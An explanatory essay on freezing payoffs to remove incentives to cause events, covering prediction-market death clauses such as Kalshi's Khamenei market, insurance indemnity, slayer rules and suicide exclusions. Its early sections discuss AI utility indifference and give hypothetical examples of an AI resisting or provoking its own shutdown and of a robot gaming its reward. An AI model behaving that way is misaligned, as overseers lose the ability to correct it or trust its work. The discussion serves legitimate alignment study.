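# Freezing payoffs at their pre-event value to remove the incentive to cause the event

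## What it means to freeze a payoff

Whoever sets a payoff can freeze it by deciding in advance that, if a particular event happens, the holder will get what the payoff was worth just before. This removes the motive to cause the event for anyone who would otherwise gain from it. Some betting exchanges freeze payoffs when traders have bet on a person's career and that person dies. Insurers follow a related rule when a building burns, and since 2010 researchers have tried to build the same idea into AI systems that people may need to switch off.

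The easiest example is a bet on whether a national leader will leave office by the end of the year, when the leader may die first. Bets like this trade as event contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the usual form as a "Yes" contract that pays $1 if the outcome happens before the deadline and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract that pays the reverse. Traders commonly read a Yes price of $0.60 as a 60% chance of the outcome. Here the contract is about leaving office, but "the event" that nobody should be paid to cause is the leader's death.

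Suppose everyone agrees that the leader, if still alive at the deadline, has a 30% chance of having left office. Ignoring the possibility of death, a Yes contract is worth $0.30, and someone who holds 10,000 expects $3,000. If the leader dies, the holder's payout depends on the contract's terms.

If the contract pays in full, death counts as leaving office, so the holder collects $10,000 and is $7,000 better off for the death. Under forfeiture, death does not count as leaving, so the holder gets nothing and is $3,000 worse off. *LEAVEOFFICE*, a set of contract terms from the US exchange Kalshi, has a forfeiture clause. Under a frozen payoff, the holder receives the last price before the death, $0.30 a contract, and neither gains nor loses from the death. Kalshi's *PERSONPRES*, the terms for a contract on who will become US president, works this way. Exchanges have applied different rules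 to the same death. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that when Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, died in February 2026, PredictIt paid Yes holders in full and Kalshi settled at the last price before his death.

The No side matters too, because the two sides split a dollar between them whatever happens. Per contract, with the Yes side worth $0.30 and the No side $0.70 before the death:

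| If the leader dies | Yes holder gets | Yes holder's gain | No holder gets | No holder's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full payment | $1.00 | +$0.70 | $0.00 | −$0.70 |
| Forfeiture | $0.00 | −$0.30 | $1.00 | +$0.30 |
| Frozen at last price | $0.30 | $0.00 | $0.70 | $0.00 |

Forfeiture is strict on the Yes holder, but the forfeited money goes to the No holder, who then profits from the death. Only freezing the payoff gives neither side anything to gain from it.

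The rule also changes the contract's trading price. If the chance of death is 10%, a contract that pays in full should trade at 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $1, or $0.37, and one that forfeits should trade at $0.27. The price P of a contract frozen at its own last price satisfies P = 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × P, so P = $0.30. This price excludes the chance of death, so it is the value required for the freeze.

### The general form

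Money is only one kind of payoff. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the agent gives each outcome. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. For the trader above, dollars stand in for utility.

Let V be what the agent expects if the event does not happen, R what it gets if the event does happen, and p the event's probability. The agent's expected payoff is

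(1 − p)V + pR.

If the agent raises p without changing V or R, its expected payoff changes by the increase in p times R − V. So R − V is what the event is worth to the agent per unit of probability. For the holder of 10,000 contracts under full payment, R − V is $7,000, and each extra percentage point of risk to the leader's life is worth $70. That is a weak motive, but it grows with the position. *PERSONPRES* allows an individual a position of $7 million on one candidate. If a position with a payout of that size paid in full on a death, the same percentage point would be worth $49,000.

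*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example where R is above V. A robot at a concert hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door and later serves drinks, earning a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband. A human checks one attendee in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if it got that person's wristband wrong. Here the event is "this attendee has a wristband". If the attendee has one, the robot can earn 1 point at the bar (R = 1), and if not, it can earn nothing (V = 0). The robot expects about 0.50 points per attendee if it judges honestly by appearance, and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, including teenagers. The penalty takes away only 0.005 points on average, far too little to make honest judging the better choice.

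R is below V if, for example, an AI system expects 100 units of utility from carrying on with its task and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button. R − V is then −100. If the system puts the chance of a press at 20%, disabling the button is worth 20 units to it, even if it has no wish to survive. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system built to make paperclips, which resists being switched off simply because it expects fewer paperclips afterwards. The obvious fix is to give the system extra utility for being shut down, but if this raises R above V, the incentive reverses. At R = 120, the system expects 20 more units from a certain press than from no press, so it has a reason to push the button itself or provoke its programmers into pushing it.

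A positive R − V therefore rewards causing the event, and a negative one rewards preventing it. Whether the incentive to prevent it is a problem depends on the event. It is harmless for a policyholder to work hard to prevent fires, but a machine that works hard to prevent its own shutdown is the problem the shutdown button was meant to solve.

Freezing sets R equal to V. The expected payoff becomes (1 − p)V + pV = V, which does not depend on p. For an AI, the designer can do this by adding V − R to the agent's utility whenever the event happens, which is essentially what Armstrong (2010) proposed in *Utility indifference*. This is attractive because adding a constant to a utility function does not change which action is best. The extra amount changes how the agent compares the button being pressed with it not being pressed, but once someone has pressed it, the agent ranks its remaining options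 as it would have without the extra amount.

### Choices that every version makes

The algebra treats V as a known number. In practice somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate may not match the agent's own.

Under *PERSONPRES*, Kalshi by default uses the last traded price as the market's estimate. A committee decides instead if that price is missing, inconsistent with the prices of related contracts, or unfair in the exchange's judgment. *EFFECTIVELEAVE*, Kalshi's terms for contracts on people leaving a job, goes further and lets the exchange settle at the "last fair price" in its sole discretion. Armstrong's scheme uses the agent's own probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that when the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designer has to do the calculation in the agent's model, because the agent acts on that model.

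A market price fails this test for anyone who disagrees with it. Suppose a Yes holder thinks the leader has a 60% chance of leaving, while the market has it at 30%. By this holder's estimate, V is $0.60 but the freeze pays $0.30, so the leader's death costs the holder $0.30 a contract. People on both the Yes and No sides mostly hold positions they think are underpriced, so the typical trader in a frozen market would slightly prefer the leader to live, which seems harmless. However, a holder who wants to sell a large position in a thin market could gain from the death, because selling 10,000 contracts would push the price down, whereas the freeze pays the last price for all of them.

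The estimate can also be taken too early or too late. If the leader opened resignation talks this morning, yesterday's price is below V. But once the death is 99% likely and still unconfirmed, a trader who pays $0.50 for a frozen contract with a V of $0.30 loses only a fifth of a cent in expectation, so there is almost nothing to keep the price near V. InGame, a trade publication, reported that traders in the Khamenei market appeared able to move the settlement price during this interval. Kalshi's newer Rule 6.3(e), which took effect in March 2026, lets the exchange go further back, to the last price before the circumstances of the death became known or reasonably anticipated, according to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*.

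The R − V that drives an agent's behavior is a sum over all its stakes in the event, and a freeze sets only one term to zero. After Khamenei's death, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that "we design the rules to prevent people from profiting from death" (Michigan Public, 2026). Those rules apply only to contracts on Kalshi. Breen notes that Polymarket's international platform listed a comparable contract on Khamenei with no such clause. In the running example, a trader with 10,000 frozen contracts on one exchange and 2,000 that pay in full on another still gains $1,400 from the death. The sum also includes inheritances, political aims and grudges, which no exchange can freeze.

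### Freeze, withhold, or score elsewhere

An agent's gain from interfering is (R − V) times the change it can make in p. A remedy can act on either factor.

The goal of freezing is to make R − V exactly zero. Armstrong's utility indifference and death clauses like Kalshi's are both examples. The insurance principle of indemnity is a rough example too. It limits a policy's payout to the loss, so the owner of a burnt warehouse ends up with about what the warehouse was worth.

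Withholding lowers R without trying to match V. Insurers do this when they refuse to pay an arsonist, as do forfeiture clauses. The insurer's refusal has the advantage that it can depend on who caused the loss, so honest policyholders stay covered. A legislature can withhold more thoroughly by forbidding the stake. Since 2010, US law has allowed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these exchanges, to bar event contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Without a contract there is no V or R, so nobody on either side has a stake in the event. There is also no price, which is a loss if, as the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) argues, such prices carry useful information about how likely events are.

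The remaining family keeps the agent's reward from depending on anything the agent can influence. It grew out of forecasting, where the payoff is a score. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A common one is the negative of the squared error, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of −0.21 from reporting 0.30, but −0.25 from reporting either 0.10 or 0.50.

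A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts as long as the forecaster can't influence the event. A forecaster who can make the event certain, and then predicts it with certainty, gets a perfect score of 0. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, gave the example of a company's internal market on whether a product will ship, which may reward sabotage. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modeled forecasts that change the outcome, as a published prediction of a bank run might, and found that proper scoring rules can then reward manipulation through the forecast alone.

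One answer is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Occasionally, at random, the system's answer goes to an automatic scorer and no person sees it. The system earns a score only on these occasions. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets zero whatever follows. The system cannot change how often its answer is hidden from people, so the other factor in the product, its power over p, is zero. An answer that nobody has read also cannot have helped to make itself true, provided that the system cannot tamper with the scorer.

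### What is still in dispute

Critics of freezing have raised three questions, one of which is whether the agent can move the reference value or exploit it when it is out of date. For example, a Yes holder might learn before the market does that the leader has dropped all plans to resign. The contract is then worth perhaps $0.05, but it would still pay $0.30 if the leader died.

Freezing an agent's payoff can also make it act as if the event could not happen. If the agent gets the same amount when the event happens, whatever it did beforehand, it gains nothing by preparing for the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that if an agent cannot affect the event's probability and its reward is a fixed constant whenever the event happens, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes the event is impossible. It would bet against the event at any odds. This hardly matters for a trader, but a machine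 that acts as if it could not be shut down may have no reason to keep its shutdown button working.

The last question is how much the impossibility results rule out. Shi and colleagues proved that paying a group of forecasters without rewarding any harmful act can, in the worst case, raise the cost in proportion to the size of the group, compared with a scheme that ignores the problem. For the shutdown button, Arbital's entry describes the original indifference proposal as flawed and the problem as open. It is less clear whether such results count against freezing itself or only against particular ways of doing it.

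## Insurers: pay only the loss, and nothing to whoever caused it

A fire policy pays out when a building burns and a life policy pays out when someone dies, so insurers had to deal with the incentive to cause the event long before betting exchanges did. Insurers and the courts settled on several rules that work together. Some come close to freezing the payoff, and others withhold it.

### Insurable interest

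In eighteenth-century London, people could buy life insurance policies on strangers, and they did so on politicians, prisoners awaiting trial and public figures whom the newspapers reported to be ill. Such a buyer loses nothing when the insured person dies, so R − V, the amount by which the event leaves the buyer better off, is the whole payout.

Parliament acted against the practice with the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, whose preamble describes it as "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act voids any policy on a life or other event if the buyer has no interest in that life or event, or is simply gambling. The buyer must have what lawyers call an insurable interest, meaning that they stand to lose something if the event happens, as a lender does when a borrower dies in debt.

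The Act also caps the payout at the value of that interest. Suppose a merchant has lent £1,000 to a friend and will lose the money if the friend dies. A policy on the friend's life can pay the merchant at most £1,000, so the death leaves the merchant no better off. This is a frozen payoff whose reference value is the size of the loan.

In practice, life insurance payouts are only loosely frozen. In *Dalby v India and London Life* (1854), an English court decided that the buyer of a life policy needs an interest only on the day the policy begins. If the friend repays the loan and the merchant keeps paying the premiums, the merchant still receives £1,000 when the friend dies, despite having lost nothing on the loan. English law also puts no limit on people's interest in their own lives, because nobody can appraise it. A parent can therefore buy as much cover as an insurer will sell, and the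 family may well be richer after the parent's death. Life insurers need other protections as a result.

### Indemnity and exclusions

Property is easier because it has a price. Under the principle of indemnity, the insurer usually pays what the property was worth just before the damage, so R − V is zero for a $1 million warehouse that burns down. If the owner has to bear the first $50,000 of each loss as a deductible, R − V is −$50,000, which gives the owner a reason to fix faulty wiring.

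Paying only the loss works even if nobody finds out who lit the fire. An owner who burns down a $1 million building and escapes suspicion gets $1 million, and so gains nothing.

An exclusion leaves a policyholder who caused the loss far below the pre-event value, instead of freezing the payoff there. Property policies typically exclude damage that the policyholder caused on purpose, so an owner who burns down the warehouse and gets caught is $1 million worse off. How well this deters arson depends on the insurer's ability to prove it. Let q be the chance of proof and S the amount of cover. An owner who burns the warehouse gives up a building worth $1 million for an expected payout of (1 − q)S. If S is $1 million, the owner expects to lose money at any q above zero. If S is $1.4 million, arson is profitable on average unless q is above 29%, leaving aside the prospect of prison.

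So an exclusion matters most where indemnity has failed. Indemnity often fails because the appraised value is more than the building is worth to its owner. The insurer's appraiser may value a warehouse at $1 million even though nobody will buy it, and an owner who needs cash by the end of the month would rather have the insurance money. Indemnity can't remove that motive, since it freezes the payoff at someone else's estimate of V.

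Life insurance cannot limit the payout to an appraised value, so it relies much more on exclusions. The best known is the slayer rule, which bars a killer from collecting money that falls due on the victim's death. In *Mutual Life v. Armstrong* (1886), Benjamin Hunter had acquired the rights to a policy on John Armstrong's life and then murdered him. The US Supreme Court wrote that a killer could no more collect insurance on the victim's life than an arsonist could collect it on the building he burned.

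Three years later New York's highest court applied the same idea to inheritance in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, fearing that he was about to change a will that favored Elmer. The state's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the majority held that nobody may profit from their own crime. A dissenting judge thought the court should not add an exception that the law didn't contain.

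The slayer rule lets innocent beneficiaries keep their money, which a full freeze would not. But it also leaves R − V positive for anyone who can't be proved guilty. For a beneficiary who sees a 10% chance of getting away with murder, a $500,000 policy still has an expected payout of $50,000, so deterrence depends on the criminal penalty outweighing that sum.

### The no-sabotage condition

A policy can satisfy the principle of indemnity and still reward destruction. The principle limits the total payout to the total loss, which removes the gain from starting a fire. But once a small fire has started, the owner's incentive to let it burn rather than put it out depends on how much more the insurer will pay for a bigger loss.

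Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, ran into this problem when they asked why policies have deductibles. Part of an insurer's cost of handling a claim is the same whether the claim is small or large. They showed that if policyholders always behave honestly, the best policy in their model saves on these costs with what Lauzier (2021), in *Insurance design and arson-type risks*, calls a completely disappearing deductible, rather than an ordinary one. The policyholder bears all of a small loss, part of a medium one and none of a large one.

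Lauzier's running example is a cyclist whose bicycle a driver has damaged. The cyclist has a certificate showing that the driver was at fault, but nobody has yet recorded the extent of the damage. Suppose the bicycle cost $5,000 and the deductible shrinks steadily from $1,000 for a $1,000 loss to nothing for a $5,000 loss, whereas a straight deductible would stay at $1,000. For losses in that range, the policy pays 1.25 times the amount by which the loss exceeds $1,000.

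| Damage | Disappearing deductible pays | Cyclist bears | Straight deductible pays | Cyclist bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $1,250 | $750 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Neither policy ever pays more than the loss. But under the disappearing deductible, a cyclist with $2,000 of damage can damage the bicycle further before photographing it and come out $750 ahead, because each extra dollar of damage raises the payout by $1.25. Under the straight deductible, each extra dollar of damage raises the payout by only one dollar, so the cyclist gains nothing by adding to it. Huberman and colleagues concluded that deductibles exist to control this temptation to increase the damage.

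In general, the payout must grow by no more than a dollar for each extra dollar of loss, so that the policyholder's share never shrinks as the loss grows. Economists call this the no-sabotage condition, after a 2003 paper by Carlier and Dana. They usually pair it with a second condition, that the payout must never shrink as the loss grows. *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility* (2020) explains that a policy that pays less for a larger loss gives the policyholder a reason to under-report.

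The limit is slightly looser if destroying things takes effort or money. Lauzier assumes that each dollar of damage costs the policyholder a further β dollars to cause, so the payout can grow by up to 1 + β dollars for each dollar of loss. The disappearing deductible in the table would be just about safe if causing each dollar of damage cost the cyclist a further 25 cents in effort or money.

Policies that pay nothing until the loss reaches some threshold are worse. One such policy might pay nothing on losses under $1,000 but cover everything above the first $400 on losses of $1,000 or more. A cyclist with $900 of damage would get nothing. Another $100 of damage would bring a payout of $600, so the cyclist would bear $400 instead of $900.

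Lauzier also proves that an insurer should never want to sell a policy that gives buyers a reason to cause damage. Under the disappearing deductible, a cyclist with $2,000 of damage smashes the bicycle and collects $5,000, with no deductible. The insurer could leave the cyclist just as well off by paying $2,000 for the original damage, which would save it $3,000. It can do the same at every size of loss, and buyers will prefer the resulting policy because it costs less to provide. The possibility of sabotage still hurts honest buyers. With a fixed cost per claim, the cyclist would do better with a policy that skipped small losses and paid generously on large ones, but the cyclist has no believable way to promise to leave the bicycle alone.

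Much of the theory now assumes the condition. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026), for instance, considers only policies that satisfy it. Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, impose it on bonds whose investors lose their money if a disaster is bad enough. Many early bonds of this type paid out in full as soon as losses crossed a threshold. If the trigger is the insurer's own total claims, an insurer just short of the threshold has a reason to settle a few claims generously, even though it can't cause a hurricane. Medina and Wei's best design pays nothing up to a certain loss and then pays dollar for dollar until the bond runs out. They point to recent World Bank bonds for Mexico ($595 million) and Chile ($350 million) that replace the single threshold with steps or a sliding scale.

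At least one paper argues for an exception. *The Design of Optimal Re-Insurance Contracts when Losses are Clustered* (2025) derives an optimal contract between two insurers in which the payout grows faster than the loss. The paper gives two reasons why this should not lead to sabotage. The first is that the payout is always below the loss, which isn't convincing by itself because the same is true of the disappearing deductible. The second is much better. Each loss in the model makes further losses more likely, so an insurer that inflated one loss would bring more on itself, which acts like a large β.

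### Over-insurance

People often have more cover than their property is worth. A policy may promise the cost of rebuilding in a neighborhood where houses sell for less than that, or prices may have dropped since the owner bought the policy. Indemnity is supposed to limit the payout to the property's value just before the loss, but some US states override that limit. Under a valued-policy law, an insurer that has sold $300,000 of cover on a house has to pay $300,000 if a fire destroys it, even if the house was worth $200,000 just before the fire. Wisconsin passed the first of these laws in 1874.

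Valued-policy laws sensibly give an insurer a reason to check a house's value before selling the policy. Without them, it can collect premiums on $300,000 for years and discover only after a fire that the house was worth less. But the laws also freeze the payoff at an old reference value, so if the house has since lost a third of its value, R − V is $100,000.

It also breaks the no-sabotage condition, because it generally applies only to total losses. If a fire does $180,000 of damage to this house, the insurer pays $180,000 for repairs. If the fire also destroys the remaining $20,000 of value, the insurer pays $300,000. The last $20,000 of damage raises the payout by $120,000, so the owner has little reason to call the fire department quickly.

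### The suicide clause

Most life policies withhold the death benefit if the insured person dies by suicide soon after buying the policy. The family usually gets back only the premiums. In most countries this exclusion expires after one to three years, and the insurer then treats suicide like any other death. *Suicide and Life Insurance* (Chen, Choi and Sawada, 2008) lists no exclusion in Denmark and Sweden, one year in Australia, two in most US states and three in Germany. Until 1993, Belgian insurers never paid for suicide.

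Insurers give two reasons for the suicide clause. Legal & General's *Does Life Insurance Cover Suicide?* says the British insurer wants to reduce the financial incentive for suicide. Munich Re's *Suicide*, a guide for claims staff, describes the clause as protection against people who already intend suicide when they buy the policy. Economists call the first problem moral hazard and the second adverse selection. The payoff leads to an additional death only in the case of moral hazard, since with adverse selection the insurer loses money on a death that would have happened anyway.

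The time limit makes more sense as a response to adverse selection than to moral hazard, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to buy a policy and then wait two years. A permanent exclusion would reduce moral hazard more, but it would also deny many bereaved families the support that life insurance is meant to provide.

If the payout influences suicide, there should be few suicides before the exclusion expires and more just after, which is roughly what insurers' records show. Chen and colleagues cite a 2006 dissertation by Tseng, who used data from large US insurers and found that the suicide rate among policyholders quadrupled once the exclusion ended. RGA's *Suicide Facts and Prevention* (2016), which uses US data from a company that insures other insurers, reports that suicides peak in the first month after the exclusion and stay elevated afterwards. Between 2009 and 2013, suicides after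 the exclusion period accounted for about 5% of the money paid on claims.

Part of such a jump can come from calculating suicide rates from the amounts paid. Munich Re's *Analysis of General and Insured Population Suicides in the U.S.* calculates rates this way for each policy year. During the exclusion the insurer mostly just returns premiums, so a suicide on a $500,000 policy may enter the figures as a few thousand dollars. The rates would therefore jump at the end of the second year even if the number of deaths never changed. However, they would then stay at the new level, with no extra peak in the first month, so this can't fully explain RGA's pattern.

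The timing looks different in Hong Kong. *A study on the effect of exclusion period on the suicidal risk* (Yip and Chen, 2014) examined claims from 1997 to 2011 at a major insurer with a 12-month exclusion. Of 1,243 deaths, 106 were suicides. The study found a higher risk after the exclusion ended, but suicide claims were most frequent around day 1,039 of the policy, about 22 months later. That doesn't fit well with people waiting for the exclusion to end, though 106 deaths are too few to locate a peak very precisely. The average payout was about a third higher for suicides than for other deaths. This could mean that larger sums are a stronger incentive, or that people who already felt at risk bought more cover.

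Chen and colleagues tried to identify cause and effect by comparing OECD countries from 1980 to 2002. They used the length of the suicide exclusion to isolate differences in insurance buying that were unrelated to suicide risk, and found that suicide rates mostly rose with spending on life insurance. The method depends on countries not choosing their exclusions in response to suicide, but Japan did. Suicides there rose from 24,391 in 1997 to 32,863 in 1998, and in 2000 the exclusion went from one year to two. Chen and colleagues argue that the delay between the rise and the longer exclusion keeps this from undermining the method. They also concede that separating moral hazard from adverse selection would require data on individuals.

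Insured people nevertheless die by suicide less often than others. Munich Re found that the US population rate was 2.3 times the insured rate between 2007 and 2016, after adjusting for age and sex. Income explains only some of the gap, since the rate in the richest 30% of counties was still about twice the insured rate. But insurers ask about health before they sell a policy and turn some people away, so the payout could still influence some deaths even though the overall rate is low. RGA notes that more than 90% of people who die by suicide have an underlying mental illness, which suggests that money is rarely the whole explanation. Most likely, the payout affects the timing of some deaths and causes a smaller number that nobody has managed to count.

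Japan nevertheless lengthened the exclusion to three years in 2005. The Hong Kong insurer Bowtie extended its exclusion from one year to two for policies issued from September 13, 2024, and a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would make the same change there.

### Event contracts sold as cover

In November 2026 Kalshi began offering a product that looks like insurance but has almost none of these rules. Gouker (2026) explains in *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover* that a customer picks an upcoming concert and a maximum payout, then gets a price for a contract that pays if the organizers cancel or postpone the show. Buyers apparently don't need a ticket. Kalshi also offers contracts on rain, for which the customer chooses the place, period, amount of rainfall and payout.

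Businesses were already using Kalshi's ordinary contracts in a similar way. About 500 firms have bought them to hedge against risks such as tariffs, snowstorms and power outages, according to company figures that Sellers (2026) reports in *Kalshi is selling small businesses "microinsurance"*. *Prediction markets are now ‘bespoke insurance’ for businesses* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Los Angeles hospitality group that placed a $60,000 trade to make up for the revenue it would lose if the Dodgers missed the World Series.

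The contract pays quickly because payment depends on a public fact, so nobody has to inspect a damaged building or go through a restaurant's accounts. But the buyer bears basis risk, the chance that the payout won't match the actual loss. For example, a shop may lose a day's trade to a storm that drops slightly too little rain to trigger the contract.

Dropping the proof of loss also drops insurable interest and indemnity. If a fan who has spent $800 on nonrefundable travel picks an $800 payout, a cancellation leaves R − V at about zero, as a good insurance policy would. But the fan can also pick $5,000, and so can somebody with no ticket and no travel plans. *Is a Kalshi-style weather contract insurance?* (Green, 2026) uses insurable interest to distinguish insurance from a financial contract, and by that test Kalshi Cover is a financial contract. The no-sabotage condition also fails, because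 the payout of a fixed-sum contract jumps at the threshold, as it did under the bicycle policy that ignored small losses.

The main protection for these contracts is that most buyers can't influence the event. A restaurant group cannot make the Dodgers lose, and nobody can make it rain all week. This protection is strong for rainfall but much weaker for concerts, where one anonymous threat to the venue might be enough to cancel the show. A show may also be cancelled because the singer is hurt or dead, so a concert contract is partly a bet on the singer's health unless it has a death clause like the one in Kalshi's presidential contracts.

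## Exchanges: settle at the last price before a death

Kalshi's death carve-out comes closer to a pure frozen payoff than most insurance does. The exchange pays both sides based on the last price before the death, so it doesn't have to prove who caused the death or appraise anyone's loss.

The clause lets Kalshi list contracts on whether leaders will stay in power without rewarding anyone for killing them. Mansour defended the Khamenei market on these grounds on the day Khamenei died, in a statement that Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes at length. A change of leadership in Iran would affect oil prices and national security far beyond the country, so a public estimate of its likelihood is useful. Autocrats also sometimes lose power without dying. Mansour cited Venezuela, where the United States had captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

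Some traders would prefer no carve-out, pointing out that oil futures already let people profit from wars and deaths. Mansour replied that a contract that settles directly on a death is different, and that US-regulated exchanges may not list one. The size of the reward supports this reply. If a leader's death raised the oil price by 10%, someone who owned $10,000 of oil would make $1,000. Someone who had spent $10,000 on Yes contracts at 2 cents each would collect $500,000 if the contracts paid in full.

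Under the Khamenei contract, the exchange pays both sides "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)" if the leader "leaves solely because they have died". Because of the word "solely", the contract should pay $1 if plotters depose the leader on Monday and shoot him on Tuesday, since he left office alive. If they shoot him while he is still in office, it pays the last price.

If the last price is missing, inconsistent or unfair, Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee, which is listed in Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024), decides how to settle the market. Prices can be inconsistent when a market has several deadlines. Anyone who leaves office before March 1 has also left before April 1, so the March contract should never cost more than the April one. If a leader died with March at 30 cents and April at 25, at least one price would be wrong, and the committee would have to decide how to divide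 the money fairly.

### What the price means

Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of leaving office alive before the deadline, a 30% chance of dying in office before it and a 60% chance of still being in office when it arrives. A contract that pays $1 if the leader leaves is worth 40 cents if death counts as leaving and 10 cents if it doesn't.

The carve-out makes the price depend on itself. Let a be the chance of leaving alive and d the chance of dying in office. If the contract pays its own price P on death, then

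P = a + dP, so P = a / (1 − d).

Here that is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14 cents, which is the chance that the leader leaves office given that he doesn't die in office.

This formula assumes that the price stays the same until the death. A contract with a deadline usually loses value as the days pass and nothing happens, so it pays less after a death in the last week than after one in the first. If the risks of leaving and dying are spread evenly over the contract's life, the right price is closer to 12 cents. Live exits account for a quarter of the total risk in this example, so with the risk of death removed, the leader's chance of staying to the end is 0.6 to the power of ¼, or 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of leaving alive.

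Either way, the price measures something narrower than the event in the market's title. Someone who sees 14 cents needs a separate estimate of the risk of death to work out how likely a change of leader is. By the simple formula, the total chance of a change is 19% if the risk of death is 5%, and 40% if the risk of death is 30%.

This weakens Kalshi's case for the market's usefulness, especially for a leader who was 85 and facing a possible war. O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi’s Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem For Its Wall Street Ambitions*, notes that the effects Mansour listed are probably largest when a leader dies, and traders cannot hedge that case with this contract. An investment fund worried about oil prices after an assassination would get almost nothing from it. But people can still learn something from the price about resignations and bloodless coups.

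### February 28, 2026

Kalshi opened "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" around January 8, with separate contracts for several deadlines. Two traders, Risch and Gliksman (2026), give the fullest account of the terms shown to traders in their *Class Action Complaint* against Kalshi. They allege that the summary on the trading page said only that if Khamenei left office before March 1, "then the market resolves to yes", and that any death clause was in the fine print. Mansour says that the death clause was in the published rules from the start. Breen adds that it appears in the product certification that Kalshi filed with the CFTC under the name WLEADEROUT.

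On February 18, Adam Risch bought Yes contracts at 10 cents for the March 1 deadline and 28 cents for the April 1 deadline. By the night of February 27, the March contract had fallen to about 2 cents.

The first strike hit at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time on February 28. Unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death circulated all morning, but Kalshi kept the market open and featured it on its site and app. It then made things worse by posting a clarification that, if Khamenei had died, the market would settle at the last price before "confirmed reports" of his death. Nobody had confirmed his death yet, so that price was still moving, and Kalshi announced on X that the odds of his being out had "surged to 68%".

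A well-known trader called Domer complained that Kalshi had turned "a non-death market into an actual death market". The complaint was right about Kalshi's clarification. Under that wording, people who had bought before the strikes would have collected a price that had risen because Khamenei was probably dead. Kalshi later called the wording "grammatically ambiguous" and said it had meant the last price before the death itself.

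Kalshi stopped trading at 2:59 p.m., almost 14 hours after the first strike, and at 10:06 p.m. it formally closed the market. Mansour announced that the market would settle at the last price before 1:14 a.m., which the company treated as the time of death.

Reports differ on what that price was. O'Boyle gives a little under 2 cents for the contract with 23 hours left, which matches Next Event Horizon's figure. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives 39.5% as the odds when the market closed. That figure is very unlikely to be for the March 1 contract, because Yonatan Gliksman, the other plaintiff, bought that contract at an average of 6.4 cents only eight minutes before the halt. It may be for a contract with a later deadline.

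DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt* reports that Kalshi used the last price before officials confirmed the death. This fits the first clarification but not Mansour's statement, which is the better evidence of what the company did.

The volume figures are easier to reconcile. Risch and Gliksman give about $54 million across all the deadlines. Next Event Horizon counted a little over $30 million before that Saturday and about $20 million on the day, for nearly the same total. Breen's lower figure of $21.7 million may cover a single deadline or just the last day. Bloomberg gave a figure of $529 million for all of Polymarket's contracts on the timing of the strikes, but DL News attributes it to Polymarket's Khamenei market.

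### Did traders understand the clause?

If traders had understood the clause, news of the strikes should have had a limited effect on the price. Suppose that at 2:51 p.m., when Gliksman made his last purchase, traders thought it 90% likely that Khamenei was already dead. If the March contract paid in full on his death, it would have been worth at least 90 cents. If it instead paid the 2-cent price from before the strikes, it would have been worth 1.8 cents plus a small amount for the chance that he was alive and would leave office by midnight.

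Gliksman paid 6.4 cents, which is far closer to the second value, so the traders setting the price of this contract seem to have known about the carve-out. The platform displayed the price as a probability of 6–7%. To anyone who thought death counted, the contract must have looked like a bargain, since it offered odds of about 15 to 1 on something news outlets were already reporting.

The extra 4 cents or so could have come from buyers who had misread the rules, who hoped for a higher settlement price, or who thought the strikes might force Khamenei out alive. A war can raise the chance that a leader leaves office alive as well as the chance that he dies, so some increase in the price is consistent with the clause.

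The 68% is much harder to explain this way. Kalshi's post did not give a deadline, so the figure may be for a contract that was already worth much more than 2 cents. But suppose that contract traded at 30 cents before the strikes, and traders then thought there was an even chance that Khamenei was dead. Even if he was certain to leave office if still alive, the contract would be worth only 0.5 × $0.30 + 0.5 × $1, or 65 cents.

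The price makes more sense under Kalshi's first clarification. If the contract was going to settle at its price when somebody confirmed the death, paying 68 cents was reasonable for a trader who expected the price to hold. So some buyers may have read the rules carefully and believed them.

Confusion also affects what the frozen price measures. O'Boyle argues that even the price before the strikes probably included a large allowance for Khamenei's death, since ships and aircraft were already gathering. If so, the 2 cents overstated his chance of leaving alive. The error could be at most 2 cents here, but it could be much larger in a contract with months to run.

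### The refunds

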